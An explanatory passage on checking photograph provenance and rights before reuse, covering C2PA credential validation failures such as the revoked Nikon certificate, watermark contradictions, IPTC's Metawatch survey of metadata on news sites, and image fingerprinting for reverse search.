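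C2PA explains that any modification, intentional or not, breaks the hard binding. The binding has to be this strict because, if it tolerated changes that a reader would hardly notice, somebody could remove a small figure from the far shore and keep a valid signature.

If the network drops the manifest when it resizes the photograph, the agent's validator finds nothing. If the network copies the old manifest into the smaller file, the validator reports that the file was altered. This looks worse, even though the newspaper has preserved more information. Keeping metadata is therefore not enough for resized images. IPTC recommends that publishers sign every version they produce. The small version's manifest would then list the large version as its parent and record the resizing. Version 2.3 of the specification added a specific action for resizing.

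Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem by finding a link to the full-size file and validating that instead. It should do this before making any edits, because cropping the photograph to fit the company's banner will break the binding. Unless the agent's image editor also signs the result, the company will publish a copy with no valid record, and the next agent to find the picture will have less evidence to check.

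### Recovering a lost record

C2PA also allows soft bindings, which can connect a changed file with its original manifest. A soft binding is either an invisible watermark, which is an identifier hidden in the pixels, or a fingerprint of the image. Both can survive changes such as resizing or a screenshot, but not reliably.

A soft binding works only if someone has already stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository. The agent's software reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint and sends it to a lookup service, which returns the stored manifest if it finds a match. Some services need the image itself. C2PA does not run a central repository, so the software may have to query several. IPTC describes a possible shortcut in which a second, openly documented watermark identifies the service to query.

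The signature on the recovered manifest can still be valid, but the manifest may not belong to the picture the agent has. The agent cannot use the hard binding to check this, because it will not match the resized copy. Even if the lookup found the right original, someone may also have edited the copy in other ways, such as by removing the hikers.

Fingerprints can also match the wrong photograph. If a repository holds *N* images and each unrelated image has a probability *p* of matching by accident, a search will return *Np* false matches on average. In a hypothetical repository of ten million images, a probability of one in a million would produce an average of ten false matches per search, so even a small error rate can be too high for a large repository. Photographs of a popular lake from the same viewpoint would be especially easy to confuse.

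Watermarks avoid some of this confusion because each contains an identifier, but people can remove or forge them. A forger could copy a photographer's watermark into a picture she didn't take, and a lookup for that picture would then return her genuine, correctly signed manifest.

C2PA recommends that a person review any record found by fingerprint, but an agent working alone has nobody to do this. The agent can compare its picture with a thumbnail of the original, which IPTC considers a good way to confirm a watermark match. However, a thumbnail may be too small to reveal minor edits.

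The harm from a false match depends on what the agent does with the record. If the agent only uses a recovered name to ask a photographer for permission, the result is one unnecessary email. But if it publishes the picture under a recovered CC BY licence, the company may infringe the copyright of someone who never granted that licence. It would be sensible to confirm a recovered licence with a second source, such as the photographer's own website, before relying on it.

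### What the record tells an agent about permission

Neither of the two assertions that C2PA requires concerns rights, so any answer about permission has to come from information that somebody has added.

If the newspaper has added a copyright notice or licence, how far it can be trusted depends on where it is in the file. Many photographs carry this information in ordinary metadata fields outside the manifest. When the hard binding covers those fields, a validator can show that nobody has changed the notice since the file was signed. But C2PA does not treat the signer as vouching for the notice. The photographer's assistant could have typed the wrong name before the editing program signed the file, and the wrong name would still pass the validator's check.

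The manifest can also contain rights information. A claim separates the signer's own assertions from those gathered from elsewhere, and C2PA attributes only the first group to the signer. But the signer is usually a program with no way to determine who owns the picture.

The CAWG metadata assertion is better evidence, because the publisher signs it with the certificate that identifies it. It can contain the copyright notice, a caption and terms of use. If the newspaper has signed a line naming the photographer and a licensing contact, an agent that finds it knows who made the statement and whom to ask. The newspaper could still be wrong. For example, it may have bought only the right to print the photograph, in which case it cannot grant the walking company a licence, even if its signature is valid.

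CAWG has also defined a training and data-mining assertion that lets a publisher state in machine-readable form whether others may use a file for AI training or data mining. The European Commission has been assessing this and other opt-out signals for use under the AI Act. IPTC wrote in July that it expected the final list of signals in late 2026.

Putting a photograph on a home page is neither training nor data mining, so a refusal or permission in this assertion doesn't apply to the walking company's use. The assertion matters more for an agent that collects thousands of landscape photographs to train an image model. That agent should look for the assertion in each file but cannot treat its absence as consent, because the publisher may have stated a refusal elsewhere or a delivery network may have removed the assertion.

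## The revoked Nikon certificate and other misleading credentials

A camera's signature is evidence of origin only if the camera signs nothing except its own photographs. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, and validators accepted it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but months later one validator still reported the signature as valid.

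### What happened at Nikon

Nikon (2025) added the signing feature to the Z6 III in a software update on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault in it eight days later. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack had first obtained a valid credential for a photograph from a camera that had no signing certificate. Within weeks, he also signed an image of a pug.

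Nikon first suspended the service, so no more cameras could receive certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Nikon then told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch.

The pug picture still passed because the validation tools available at the time could check for revoked certificates but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to turn the check on by default.

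*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the security analysis that advised against relying on C2PA for journalism, describes a later test of Horshack's AI image with two validators that conform to the standard. Adobe Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. An agent that ran both would know that something was wrong but not what, and an agent that ran only Adobe's could publish the picture as a photograph. (The sources disagree on when Nikon revoked the certificate. PetaPixel reported it in September 2025, while the analysis gives November.)

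The revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon said in an email that credentials on pictures from the affected cameras no longer counted as proof of provenance, though most of those pictures were presumably real. An agent that finds a revoked certificate should therefore stop using the credential as evidence, but it has no reason to conclude that the picture is fake.

### Why the standard leaves the check optional

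A validator can use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the issuer whether a certificate has been revoked. The issuer then learns that somebody at a particular internet address is examining a file signed with that certificate. If every camera has its own certificate, the issuer could learn who is looking at one photographer's work. C2PA made the check optional out of concern for privacy.

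The alternative to OCSP is a certificate revocation list, which a validator downloads whole and searches locally. The specification forbids these lists. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* calls this a mistake because lists protect privacy better than OCSP. That seems right, since the issuer never learns which entry the validator looked up. However, a list covering millions of cameras could become large.

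C2PA also aims to keep old photographs verifiable. A picture that a camera signed in 2026 is still genuine if someone steals the camera's key in 2030. In its security considerations, C2PA therefore lets software fetch the revocation status when it signs a file, instead of leaving this to the validator. An issuer can also limit a revocation to signatures with certain timestamps.

This approach works for a theft with a known date, but it would not have flagged the pug picture. Nikon had not yet revoked the certificate when the camera signed the picture, so a status fetched then would have been good. The fault had also existed since the launch, so Nikon had no earlier period of reliable signatures to preserve.

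### The security analysis and its five goals

Enis Golaszewski and ten co-authors published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* in April 2026 and revised it in June. Most of them are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one works at the US National Security Agency. The paper covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme.

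The researchers read the specification for gaps and ran sample files, including photographs they had taken with a Google Pixel 10, through public validators. They also did a formal analysis, describing the protocol mathematically and using software to work out what an attacker could achieve. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* had previously modelled other security standards this way, including TLS, which protects web traffic.

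A formal analysis needs exact goals to test. The researchers found two in C2PA's specifications and added three that they consider essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | Set by | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: validators detect changes to the credential | C2PA | Fails if an attacker has a compromised key, because validators need not check for revocation |
| Weak file integrity: validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | Fails for the same reason |
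| Timestamp agreement: signer and validator agree on the time | The researchers | An attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Validator consistency: conforming validators reach the same result | The researchers | Some contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity: validators detect a change to any part of the file | The researchers | Changes to unprotected parts go unnoticed |

The researchers conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. Their verdict on the first two depends heavily on revocation. When Golaszewski and a co-author presented *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* in February, their summary still said that C2PA achieved its limited goal of making assertions tamper-evident. Their formal models had shown that the signer and validator agree on the assertions, though not on the timestamp. The published findings therefore give little reason to suspect that somebody has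 rewritten the assertions in a credential whose key is sound. But an agent cannot confirm that the key is sound unless its validator checks for revocation.

Validators contradicted each other because claims did not state which version of the specification they followed, it was not always clear which manifest was active, and validators were free to ignore malformed fields. They sometimes disagreed about whether an image was AI-generated.

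### Dates and bytes outside the signature

The weakness in timestamps comes from the order in which software creates the two signatures. The camera or editing program signs the claim first, producing *s*. The time-stamping authority then signs a hash of *s* together with the time:

*t* = Sign(authority's key, *H*(*s*) and time)

The timestamp *t* depends on *s*, but *s* does not depend on *t*, so the signature on the photograph still matches if someone replaces *t*. The researchers changed the date on a signed image this way, and validators displayed the new date without a warning. They propose putting timestamped evidence inside the part that the signer signs.

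A reliable authority certifies only the current time, so a timestamp shows that a signature existed by that date, but not when it was first made. If two websites claim the same photograph, an agent that treats the file with the earlier timestamp as the original could therefore be wrong. Someone could have replaced the timestamp on the real photographer's file with a later one, making that file look like the copy.

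The standard also lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, partly for privacy. A photographer may want to remove the location later without breaking the signature, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location for this reason. The researchers changed the coordinates in a photograph from this phone, and the validator ProofMode Verify accepted the file and displayed the false location. If a signer excluded the copyright field, someone could replace the owner's name in the same way.

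The excluded part can be much larger. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, the security researcher Buchanan (2026) published a file whose signature covered none of the picture. He reported in October that no validator he could find flagged anything unusual. The signature and its timestamp were both valid, but neither provided any evidence about the image.

C2PA cannot simply abolish exclusions. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that software must correct after it inserts the credential, so the hash cannot cover them. Buchanan suggests that the standard define which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and require validators to enforce those limits. Until then, an agent needs to know how much of the file the hash covered, which a result of "valid" does not show.

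### Expiry and certification

Some signed files have already failed validation because their certificates expired. When researchers tested an image from a pilot project by the Arizona Secretary of State, it passed in January 2025 and failed a year later in two validators, even though the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a credential like this one could fail before that period ends.

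The official list gives only limited assurance about the validators on it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that the conformance programme had no security requirements for validators and relied largely on what companies said about their own products, without examining how those products worked. This helps explain how two conforming validators could disagree about the Nikon image.

The programme sets security levels for products that sign content, and Google's Pixel Camera app holds the highest. Even so, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from that app.

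Young and colleagues at Microsoft had warned in January that ordinary offline devices could not support high-confidence results. The owner of a computer can usually replace or modify any program on it, including the one that signs credentials. A signing service in a data centre is easier to protect because its administrators have a reason to make sure it signs only accurate claims. An agent might therefore trust a credential from an image generator's servers more than one from a camera, at least about which tool made the file.

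### When the credential and the watermark disagree

The failures described so far involve a compromised signer, an unprotected part of the file or an outdated check. A credential can also mislead without any of these problems if the signer has left something out.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines AI images that carry two conflicting signals. A valid credential mentions only edits in a photo editor, while an invisible watermark in the pixels marks the image as AI-generated. Nobody has forged anything, because the specification does not require a signer to disclose that an image came from an AI model. Neither a credential validator nor a watermark detector notices the conflict, because each checks only its own signal.

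The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and prepared seven versions of each, which makes 3,500 test images.

| Version | Watermark | Credential | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | None | No signal |
| Watermarked | Yes | None | Watermark only |
| Honestly labelled | Yes | States that AI made the image | Signals agree |
| Misleadingly labelled | Yes | States only that somebody edited the image | Contradiction |
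| Misleading, after compression | Yes | As above | Contradiction |
| Misleading, after cropping | Yes | As above | Contradiction |
| Misleading, after a simulated screenshot | Yes | As above | Contradiction |

They uploaded three of these versions, all showing the same picture, to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. The tool found no credential on the first, labeled the second AI-generated, and showed the third as edited, with no mention of AI.

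The proposed joint check tests whether the file has a valid credential, whether that credential discloses AI generation, and whether the pixels contain the watermark. It reports a contradiction if the watermark is present and a valid credential does not mention AI.

The watermark was a pattern of 256 bits, and the detector counted it as present if it recovered more than three quarters of them (192). An unmarked image would match about 128 bits by chance, give or take 8, so a false detection is practically impossible if the bits behave like coin tosses. The detector recovered at least 90% of the bits in every image, even after cropping or the simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 correctly.

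The result shows that the comparison is easy when the watermark is easy to read. The researchers used a single, very robust watermark and knew which pattern to look for. A weaker watermark might not survive the same treatment, leaving the misleading credential as the only signal. The researchers also signed the files with their own certificate, so the public validator showed a warning that the issuer was not recognised. An agent that required a trusted issuer would have rejected these files for that reason alone, but a trusted certificate would have removed the warning.

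The study also could not measure how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine photograph with a valid credential, because all 500 originals came from an AI model.

Other detectors do raise false alarms. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's watermark detector labelled five images shared by politicians as AI-made or AI-edited, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five cases don't establish an error rate, but even a low rate matters when most photographs are genuine. For example, an agent might check 10,000 photographs with valid credentials that do not mention AI, 100 of which are actually watermarked AI images. If the detector finds all 100 but also flags 1% of the other 9,900, it produces 199 alarms, about half of them for genuine photographs.

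A missing watermark is even less informative to the agent. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a public website that checks images for its SynthID watermark. The site detects only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). It would presumably not have flagged the images in the study by Nemecek and colleagues, because they carried a different watermark.

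An AI model can also misread a picture even when it detects that AI was involved. Gizmodo, the publication Novak writes for, asked Google's Gemini about an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Gemini described it as a real photograph of the two men with Grimace added. An agent should keep the detector's result separate from a model's explanation of it.

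### Reversal attacks

The mistakes in Full Fact's investigation were apparently accidental, but someone could produce the same effect on purpose. Young and colleagues describe a "reversal" attack that can make a real photograph look synthetic. The attacker uses an AI tool to change a trivial detail, such as a patch of grass, and the tool records the edit in the photograph's credential. A website that reduces this record to an "AI" label then discredits the whole photograph, even though the credential's signatures are valid and its statements are true.

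An agent that took the label to mean that no copyright applies could also reuse a photographer's protected picture. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show which part of the picture was edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. An agent could then see that a person took the photograph and that AI changed only a small part of it.

The opposite attack uses a stolen certificate to give a synthetic image the credential of a camera photograph. A validator can catch this only if somebody has discovered and reported the theft and the validator checks up-to-date information. In the Nikon case, both Nikon and Horshack had made the problem public, but many validators did not check up-to-date information.

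Young and colleagues also worked out which combinations of evidence justify high confidence. They considered a file with a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint, all linked to records in a database, and found 60 possible combinations of results, of which only 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file had a valid credential whose hash matched, or its watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched. A resized photograph cannot meet either condition unless somebody has signed the resized version, so an agent will often have to work with weaker evidence.

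Young and colleagues advise that there is no need to check the watermark if the credential is valid and its hash matches. This seems to conflict with the joint check, which requires reading both the credential and the watermark, but the two address different situations. Young and colleagues assume that the image generator itself signed the file on secure servers, so the signer knew that AI had made the image and had disclosed it. Nemecek and colleagues consider an editing program that has no information about the image's earlier history. An agent usually cannot tell in advance which situation applies, so checking the watermark as well is worthwhile whenever a suitable detector is available.

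### What C2PA promises and what it has changed

Critics tested C2PA against some goals it never promised to meet. A credential records what a signer asserted, not whether the assertion is true, and the researchers themselves set three of the five goals in the security analysis. It would be unfair to call failure to meet those three a broken promise, but a user who gets opposite answers from two conforming validators still has a problem.

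C2PA appears not to have published a direct reply to the analysis. Its announcement of version 2.3 listed support for live video and more file types, and clearer records of resizing and redactions. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* says that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of its suggestions, but that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of its remaining concerns. The most important of these is probably mandatory revocation checking, which would have dealt with the Nikon image.

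Since version 2.3, according to Young and colleagues, the maker of an offline device can obtain a certificate that reflects how secure the device is. A validator could use this to distinguish a well-protected camera from an ordinary laptop. In January, however, C2PA had no guidance on how validators should display the difference, and an agent that receives only "valid" will not receive this information.

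### What a second check would have changed

An agent that relied on one validator's yes-or-no result would have made different kinds of mistakes in these cases. The table shows whether a second validator or a watermark check would have helped.

| File | First validator | Second validator | Watermark check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image signed by the Nikon | Valid in Adobe Inspect | Invalid in Verifieddit, which reveals a conflict | Helps only if the image has a watermark the detector can read |
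| AI image with a credential that mentions only edits | Valid, if the issuer is trusted | Probably the same result | Reveals the contradiction |
| Pixel photograph with an altered location | Valid, with the false location | Cannot detect the change from the hash | No help |
| Unchanged Arizona image after a year | Invalid | Also invalid in the second tool tested | No help |
| Real photograph with a small AI edit | Valid, with an AI label | Probably the same result | May confirm the use of AI, but not how much it changed |

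A second validator helps only if it checks something the first skips. Many validators use the same open-source code, and two that share its default settings are likely to make the same mistake. For the Nikon image, turning on the revocation check in one validator would have been more useful than running a second with the check off.

The agent also needs a rule for when the validators disagree. If it accepts a photograph that either validator passes, it will accept the Nikon image. If it requires both to pass the photograph, it will reject that image, but also any genuine photograph that one of them wrongly fails. For the walking company, the safer choice is to treat a conflict as a lack of evidence about origin. The agent can then look for the photographer's own page or an older copy of the picture, and use a different photograph if it finds neither.

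An agent that reads the individual validation codes instead of a yes-or-no result can see that its validator never checked the Nikon certificate for revocation, or that the Arizona image failed because of an expired certificate. It also needs to know which parts of the file the hash covered and what the credential records about AI.

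## Rights information left in images on 477 news sites

An agent can read a credential's validation codes only if the photograph still has a credential. In November 2026, IPTC found credentials in 40 of 7,350 images from news sites. Older, unsigned rights fields were more common, but nine in ten images lacked those too.

### The fields and their copies in the web page

IPTC's standard defines dozens of fields that software can embed in an image file, and an agent needs five of them to reuse a photograph. The creator is usually the photographer, the copyright notice identifies the current owner, and the credit line is the name to print beside the picture. The web statement of rights is a link to the licence terms. The licensor field identifies who can grant a licence, and can include a link to a page explaining how to get one.

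A publisher can instead put the same information in the web page using schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling page content. Google reads both versions for its image search, and its documentation includes a complete sample record for a photograph of a puppy. The table compares this record with the lead photographs on tagesschau.de, a German news site. According to IPTC's *tagesschau.de* page, none of the 20 files it sampled from the site had any IPTC fields.

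| Field in the file | schema.org property | Google's sample | tagesschau.de files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | creator | Brixton Brownstone | Nothing |
| Copyright notice | copyrightNotice | Clara Kent | Nothing |
| Credit line | creditText | Labrador PhotoLab | Nothing |
| Web statement of rights | license | Link to the licence | Nothing |
| Licensor URL | acquireLicensePage | Link to "How to use my images" | Nothing |

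The sample has three different names, so an agent that wrote to the photographer for permission would be asking the wrong person. Google can show a "Licensable" badge on images with a licence link. The badge means the owner has published terms, but the image may not be free.

Embedded fields travel with the file, while page markup applies only to the page it is on. Markup is still practical for publishers because, as CEPIC (2022), a picture industry association, points out, they can update a web page without reprocessing its images. An agent that downloads the picture of the lake and checks only the file will miss the markup, so it should save the page's rights information with the picture.

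Matching an image to its markup can be awkward because the markup identifies the image by web address. One of Google's examples gives only the address of the 800-pixel version, although the page also offers versions 320 and 480 pixels wide. An agent that downloaded a smaller version and searched the markup for that version's address would find no licence.

The file can also contain two copies of a field. IPTC explains that a JPEG stores metadata in separate headers for an older format, IIM, and a newer one, XMP. The creator, copyright notice and credit line can be in either or both. The licensor and the web statement of rights can only be in XMP, so a tool that reads only IIM may find the owner's name but can't find the licence link. If the two copies name different owners, the agent should look for other evidence before trusting either.

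### How the crawl worked

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) checks each month how much of this information remains in images on news sites. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the crawler looks for up to 20 recent articles on each site and downloads each article's lead image. It then searches the file for IPTC fields, Content Credentials and Exif data (the technical details that cameras record). Each image gets 25 points for each of four fields: creator, copyright notice, caption and credit line.

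On 1 November 2026, the crawler tried 554 sites and read 477. Of the 7,350 images it analysed, 9.9% had at least one IPTC field and 0.54% had a Content Credential. The average score was 5.1 out of 100.

Of the 477 publishers, 377 had none of the four scored fields. IPTC slightly overstates this by saying that it could find no embedded metadata for them. Its *All sites* table shows that a few, including Heise Online and the Austrian news agency APA, kept other fields in one or two images. IPTC found no metadata at all for BBC News, the Guardian, El País and the news agencies EFE and ANSA.

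The German newspaper taz scored highest, but even its records were incomplete. On IPTC's *taz* page, all 20 photographs have a creator and a credit line, and 17 have a copyright notice, but only four link to licence terms and three to a licensor. An agent reading taz would therefore usually learn whose picture it was, but not how to get permission to reuse it.

### What an agent would find in 1,000 images

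The headline figure counts images with any IPTC field, including fields such as title and date that don't contain rights information. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* gives a rate for each field in the July run, when 11.4% of images had at least one. The table converts the July and November rates into counts.

| Information in the file | Images per 1,000 | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Any IPTC field | 99 | November |
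| Creator | 71 | July |
| Credit line | 56 | July |
| Copyright notice | 52 | July |
| Link to licence terms | 16 | July |
| Link to a licensor | 12 | July |
| Content Credential | 5 | November |

These images are spread unevenly, so the average can be far from what an agent finds on a single site. It would find a creator for every image on taz and for none on the Guardian.

### Why a missing notice is not permission

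An agent that treated every image without IPTC fields as free to use would accept about 6,622 of the 7,350 images, because only about 728 had at least one field. Metawatch did not establish who owned each photograph, but news photographs are normally under copyright, and the law does not require a notice. If all 7,350 were protected, the agent would be wrong about nine images in ten. An agent that looked only for a copyright notice would make more errors, because about 95% of the July images lacked one.

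Some of the photographs are probably free, such as pictures that a US government agency took and handed out. Let *p* be the share of free images. Suppose, generously, that no free image has any rights fields and that 90% of protected images have none either. The probability that an image without fields is free is then

*p* / (*p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*)).

If *p* is 5%, the result is 5.5%. The agent learns almost nothing from finding no fields, because protected photographs lack them nearly as often as free ones do.

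In this example, rejecting every image without a notice would exclude about 370 free photographs, so an agent that finds no notice in an image file should check the page and other sources before it decides.

### Fifteen signed images

Far fewer images had Content Credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports them in 15 of the 6,845 images in the July run. Thirteen of the credentials were valid, one file had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired.

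Thirteen out of 15 is 87%, but with so few images the true share could be from about 60% to 98%. That range assumes that the images were independent, but four of them came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed another six, more than any other signer, so many of the signed images were probably AI-generated rather than news photographs.

The July share may not hold for the 40 signed images in November either. IPTC (2026) reports that all four signed images on its own site failed validation in November, for reasons it classes only as "other". At least two of those four must have passed in July, because only two of the 15 failed then. IPTC maintains the standard, but its site scored zero on the test because its images had none of the four scored fields.

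### Where the information disappears

Publishing software is one place where images lose their metadata. Melcher System's *Who kills our metadata* follows pictures by the photographer Olivier Jobard from his agency to the publishers that licensed them. The agency passed on the metadata, but the publishers' systems removed it when they shrank the pictures for the web, a practice that dates from when internet connections were slow.

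Google warns that removing metadata may be illegal in some jurisdictions, and recommends keeping at least the creator, credit line and copyright notice.

Delivery networks are another place. IPTC's *CDN analysis* groups the images by network.

| Delivery network | Images | With any IPTC field |
|---|---|---|
| None identified | 1,772 | 12.8% |
| CloudFront | 1,013 | 12.5% |
| Akamai | 1,222 | 11.9% |
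| Cloudflare | 2,545 | 7.4% |
| Fastly | 749 | 4.8% |
| Bunny | 32 | 0.0% |

Cloudflare and Fastly have lower rates of images with rights fields, but the networks cannot be the main reason most images lack them, because 87% of images had none even where the crawler identified no network. If every network had matched the rate for those images, the overall rate would have risen only from about 10% to 13%. The publishers using each network may also differ in other ways. Cloudflare's image service can keep Content Credentials, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials*.

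IPTC writes that photographers and agencies "almost certainly" embedded much of the missing metadata. That is plausible, and the Jobard pictures are an example, but the crawl does not show it. IPTC acknowledges that a single download rarely shows whether a network removed the fields or the publisher never embedded them.

Rights information was already rare in editorial images in 2018, when the image-tracking company IMATAG found a credit or copyright notice in 8% of them. Using the same definition, IPTC found one in 7.7% of its September 2026 images. Over the same period, the share with no embedded metadata rose from 80% to 89%.

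Across the four runs up to September, nine publishers started keeping metadata and 18 stopped. IMATAG found credits on 31% of the Washington Post's images in 2019, and IPTC found none in 2026. USA Today went from 0% to between 74% and 95% in those four runs, but it was not among the 100 publishers with a score above zero in November, either because the fields had gone or because the crawler could not read the site.

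### Social platforms and the Indicator audit

Social networks strip metadata too. Bray (2025), a software developer and photographer, struggled to find a single online photograph with a complete set of credentials from commercial products. He thinks stripping is a reasonable default on social media because it protects privacy. The record in one of his examples included the camera's serial number, which could help identify a photographer who wanted to stay anonymous.

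Platforms can read a file's metadata before they remove it, and several have promised to use it to label AI-generated content. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether they do in March 2026. Alexios Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI for the article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. An Indicator audit in October 2025 found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts.

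Many of the failures happened because platforms looked for the information in the wrong place. IPTC (2026) explains that Meta marks its AI images in an ordinary IPTC field, while OpenAI and Google put the same statement inside a Content Credential. LinkedIn reads credentials but not the IPTC field, so it recognised all the images from OpenAI and Google but none from Meta. Pinterest reads both, but could not interpret Google's more complex credentials. Each platform therefore missed one of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%.

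An agent may similarly report that a file has no AI label when it has one, if its metadata reader does not open credentials or its validator ignores ordinary metadata fields. It should run both tools and record which places it checked. Even the best platforms missed a third of the posts, so an agent cannot infer that an unlabelled picture on social media was taken by a camera.

The audit checked the labels users saw, not whether the files the platforms served still contained the metadata. It also covered only AI-generated content, so it does not show how often platforms lose a photographer's name.

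### Beyond news sites, and fields that are wrong

News sites are not typical of the web. A stock library has a commercial reason to keep licensing fields in its images, while the travel blog's lake photograph may never have had any. IPTC's choice of lead images probably overstates how much rights information publishers keep, because these images are the most likely to come from an agency with the credit intact. IPTC's *CNN* (2026) page bases the broadcaster's zero on two images, from articles about events in 2023. The crawler also could not read some large news sites, including Reuters, The Times and the Financial Times, which refused or blocked it.

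Metawatch examines image files but not the credits printed under the pictures. A photograph whose file contains no rights information may still have the photographer's name in its caption, where an agent can read it. The crawl therefore shows how little an agent can learn from the files alone, but not how often news pages leave photographers unnamed.

Finally, Metawatch gives points for any field that is filled in, whether or not it is correct. A creator field containing only "AP", the news agency, earns the same points as one that names the photographer. Software can also copy fields from one file to another, so a designer who reuses an old file as a template may publish a new picture under the previous photographer's name. Even signed fields can be wrong. In Bray's example from a Leica camera, the capture date was wrong because nobody had set the camera's clock, and the record gave a focal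 length of zero. If an agent finds a name or a licence link in a file, it should open any link and check that the page covers that picture.

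## Reverse image search and the Tow Center's ten press photographs

When an image file contains no rights information, that information may appear next to another copy of the picture. The travel blog doesn't credit the lake photograph, but a newspaper or stock library may have published it with the photographer's name underneath. Reverse image search looks for such copies by taking a picture instead of words and returning web pages that contain it.

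The reverse image search engine TinEye computes a fingerprint of the submitted picture and compares it with the fingerprints of all the images its crawler has collected. It ignores the picture's file name and metadata, so it works equally well on a file that has lost its copyright notice.

### A fingerprint worked out by hand

One of the simplest fingerprints, the difference hash, records only where a picture gets lighter or darker. Software turns the picture grey, shrinks it to a tiny grid and compares each square with the next. It writes 1 if the next square is lighter and 0 if it is darker (Hoyt, 2017, *Duplicate image detection with perceptual hashing in Python*).

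Suppose the lake photograph shrinks to three rows of four squares, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Row | Brightness of the four squares | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 200, 210, 220, 230 | 111 |
| Mountains | 120, 90, 140, 160 | 011 |
| Water | 60, 80, 70, 50 | 100 |

The fingerprint is 111 011 100. Software compares two fingerprints by counting the positions in which they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance.

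| Version of the photograph | Fingerprint | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111 011 100 | 0 |
| Every square 20 units brighter | 111 011 100 | 0 |
| Brighter, with a white logo in the bottom right corner | 111 011 101 | 1 |
| Mirrored | 000 001 110 | 5 |

Brightening changes every number in the grid but none of the comparisons, so the fingerprint stays the same. The logo changes one of the nine bits. Mirroring changes five, about as many as would differ from a random code, so the search would miss a mirrored copy even though a person would recognise it at once.

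Hoyt's version uses a nine-by-nine grid and compares the squares both across and down, which gives 128 bits. He used it to find duplicates among more than 200,000 travel photographs, treating two pictures as the same if they differed by at most two bits. When he allowed four or five, the software began to match pictures that were visibly different. Unrelated photographs can come that close because they often share features such as a bright sky above darker ground, and the fingerprint keeps little else. If the bits were random and independent, such matches would almost never happen.

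### Fingerprints that a model has learned

*MONET* (2026), which describes a collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators, used two kinds of fingerprint to remove duplicates. One, pHash, reduces a picture to 64 bits that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. It tolerates resizing, mild compression and small overlays, but often fails after a crop, a flip or a colour change. It also produced false matches between unrelated pictures with the same layout. In one group, a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug matched because each was a small object on a plain background.

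The second, SSCD, comes from a neural network. During training, the network sees many altered copies of pictures and learns to give copies of the same picture similar lists of numbers. Each list has 512 numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The similarity of two pictures with lists *u* and *v* is then

*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*₅₁₂*v*₅₁₂,

which is 1 for identical lists.

With three numbers instead of 512, the lake photograph might be (0.6, 0.8, 0), a cropped copy (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a photograph of another lake (0, 0.6, 0.8). The original and the crop score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the original and the other lake score 0.48. *MONET* treated pairs that scored at least 0.75 as copies. SSCD removed 5.2 million images that pHash had left in, about a fifth of the duplicates the two methods removed.

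The table compares these methods with an ordinary file hash and general image models such as CLIP, which Copyright-Bench used to pair its photographs.

| Method | Edits it usually survives | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | None | Misses a copy if one byte has changed |
| pHash | Resizing, mild compression, small overlays | Matches unrelated pictures with the same layout |
| SSCD | Also crops, flips, colour changes, added watermarks | Matches charts made from the same template |
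| General image model | Heavy changes of shape and framing | Matches different photographs of the same thing |

The last kind of mistake matters most for reuse, because two photographers who stood at the same viewpoint own separate photographs, and a licence for one doesn't cover the other.

Learned fingerprints still miss many copies. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested fingerprints for recovering lost credentials, using collections of up to 98,985 images. With the methods set to allow about one false match per ten million comparisons, the best copy detectors recognised 75.5% of the altered images, and DINOv2, a general image model, recognised 65.0%. At that error rate, a search through a billion images would return about 100 wrong pictures on average. An agent therefore has to compare each result with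 the picture it searched for before it relies on the page where the result appears.

### Why search engines return different results

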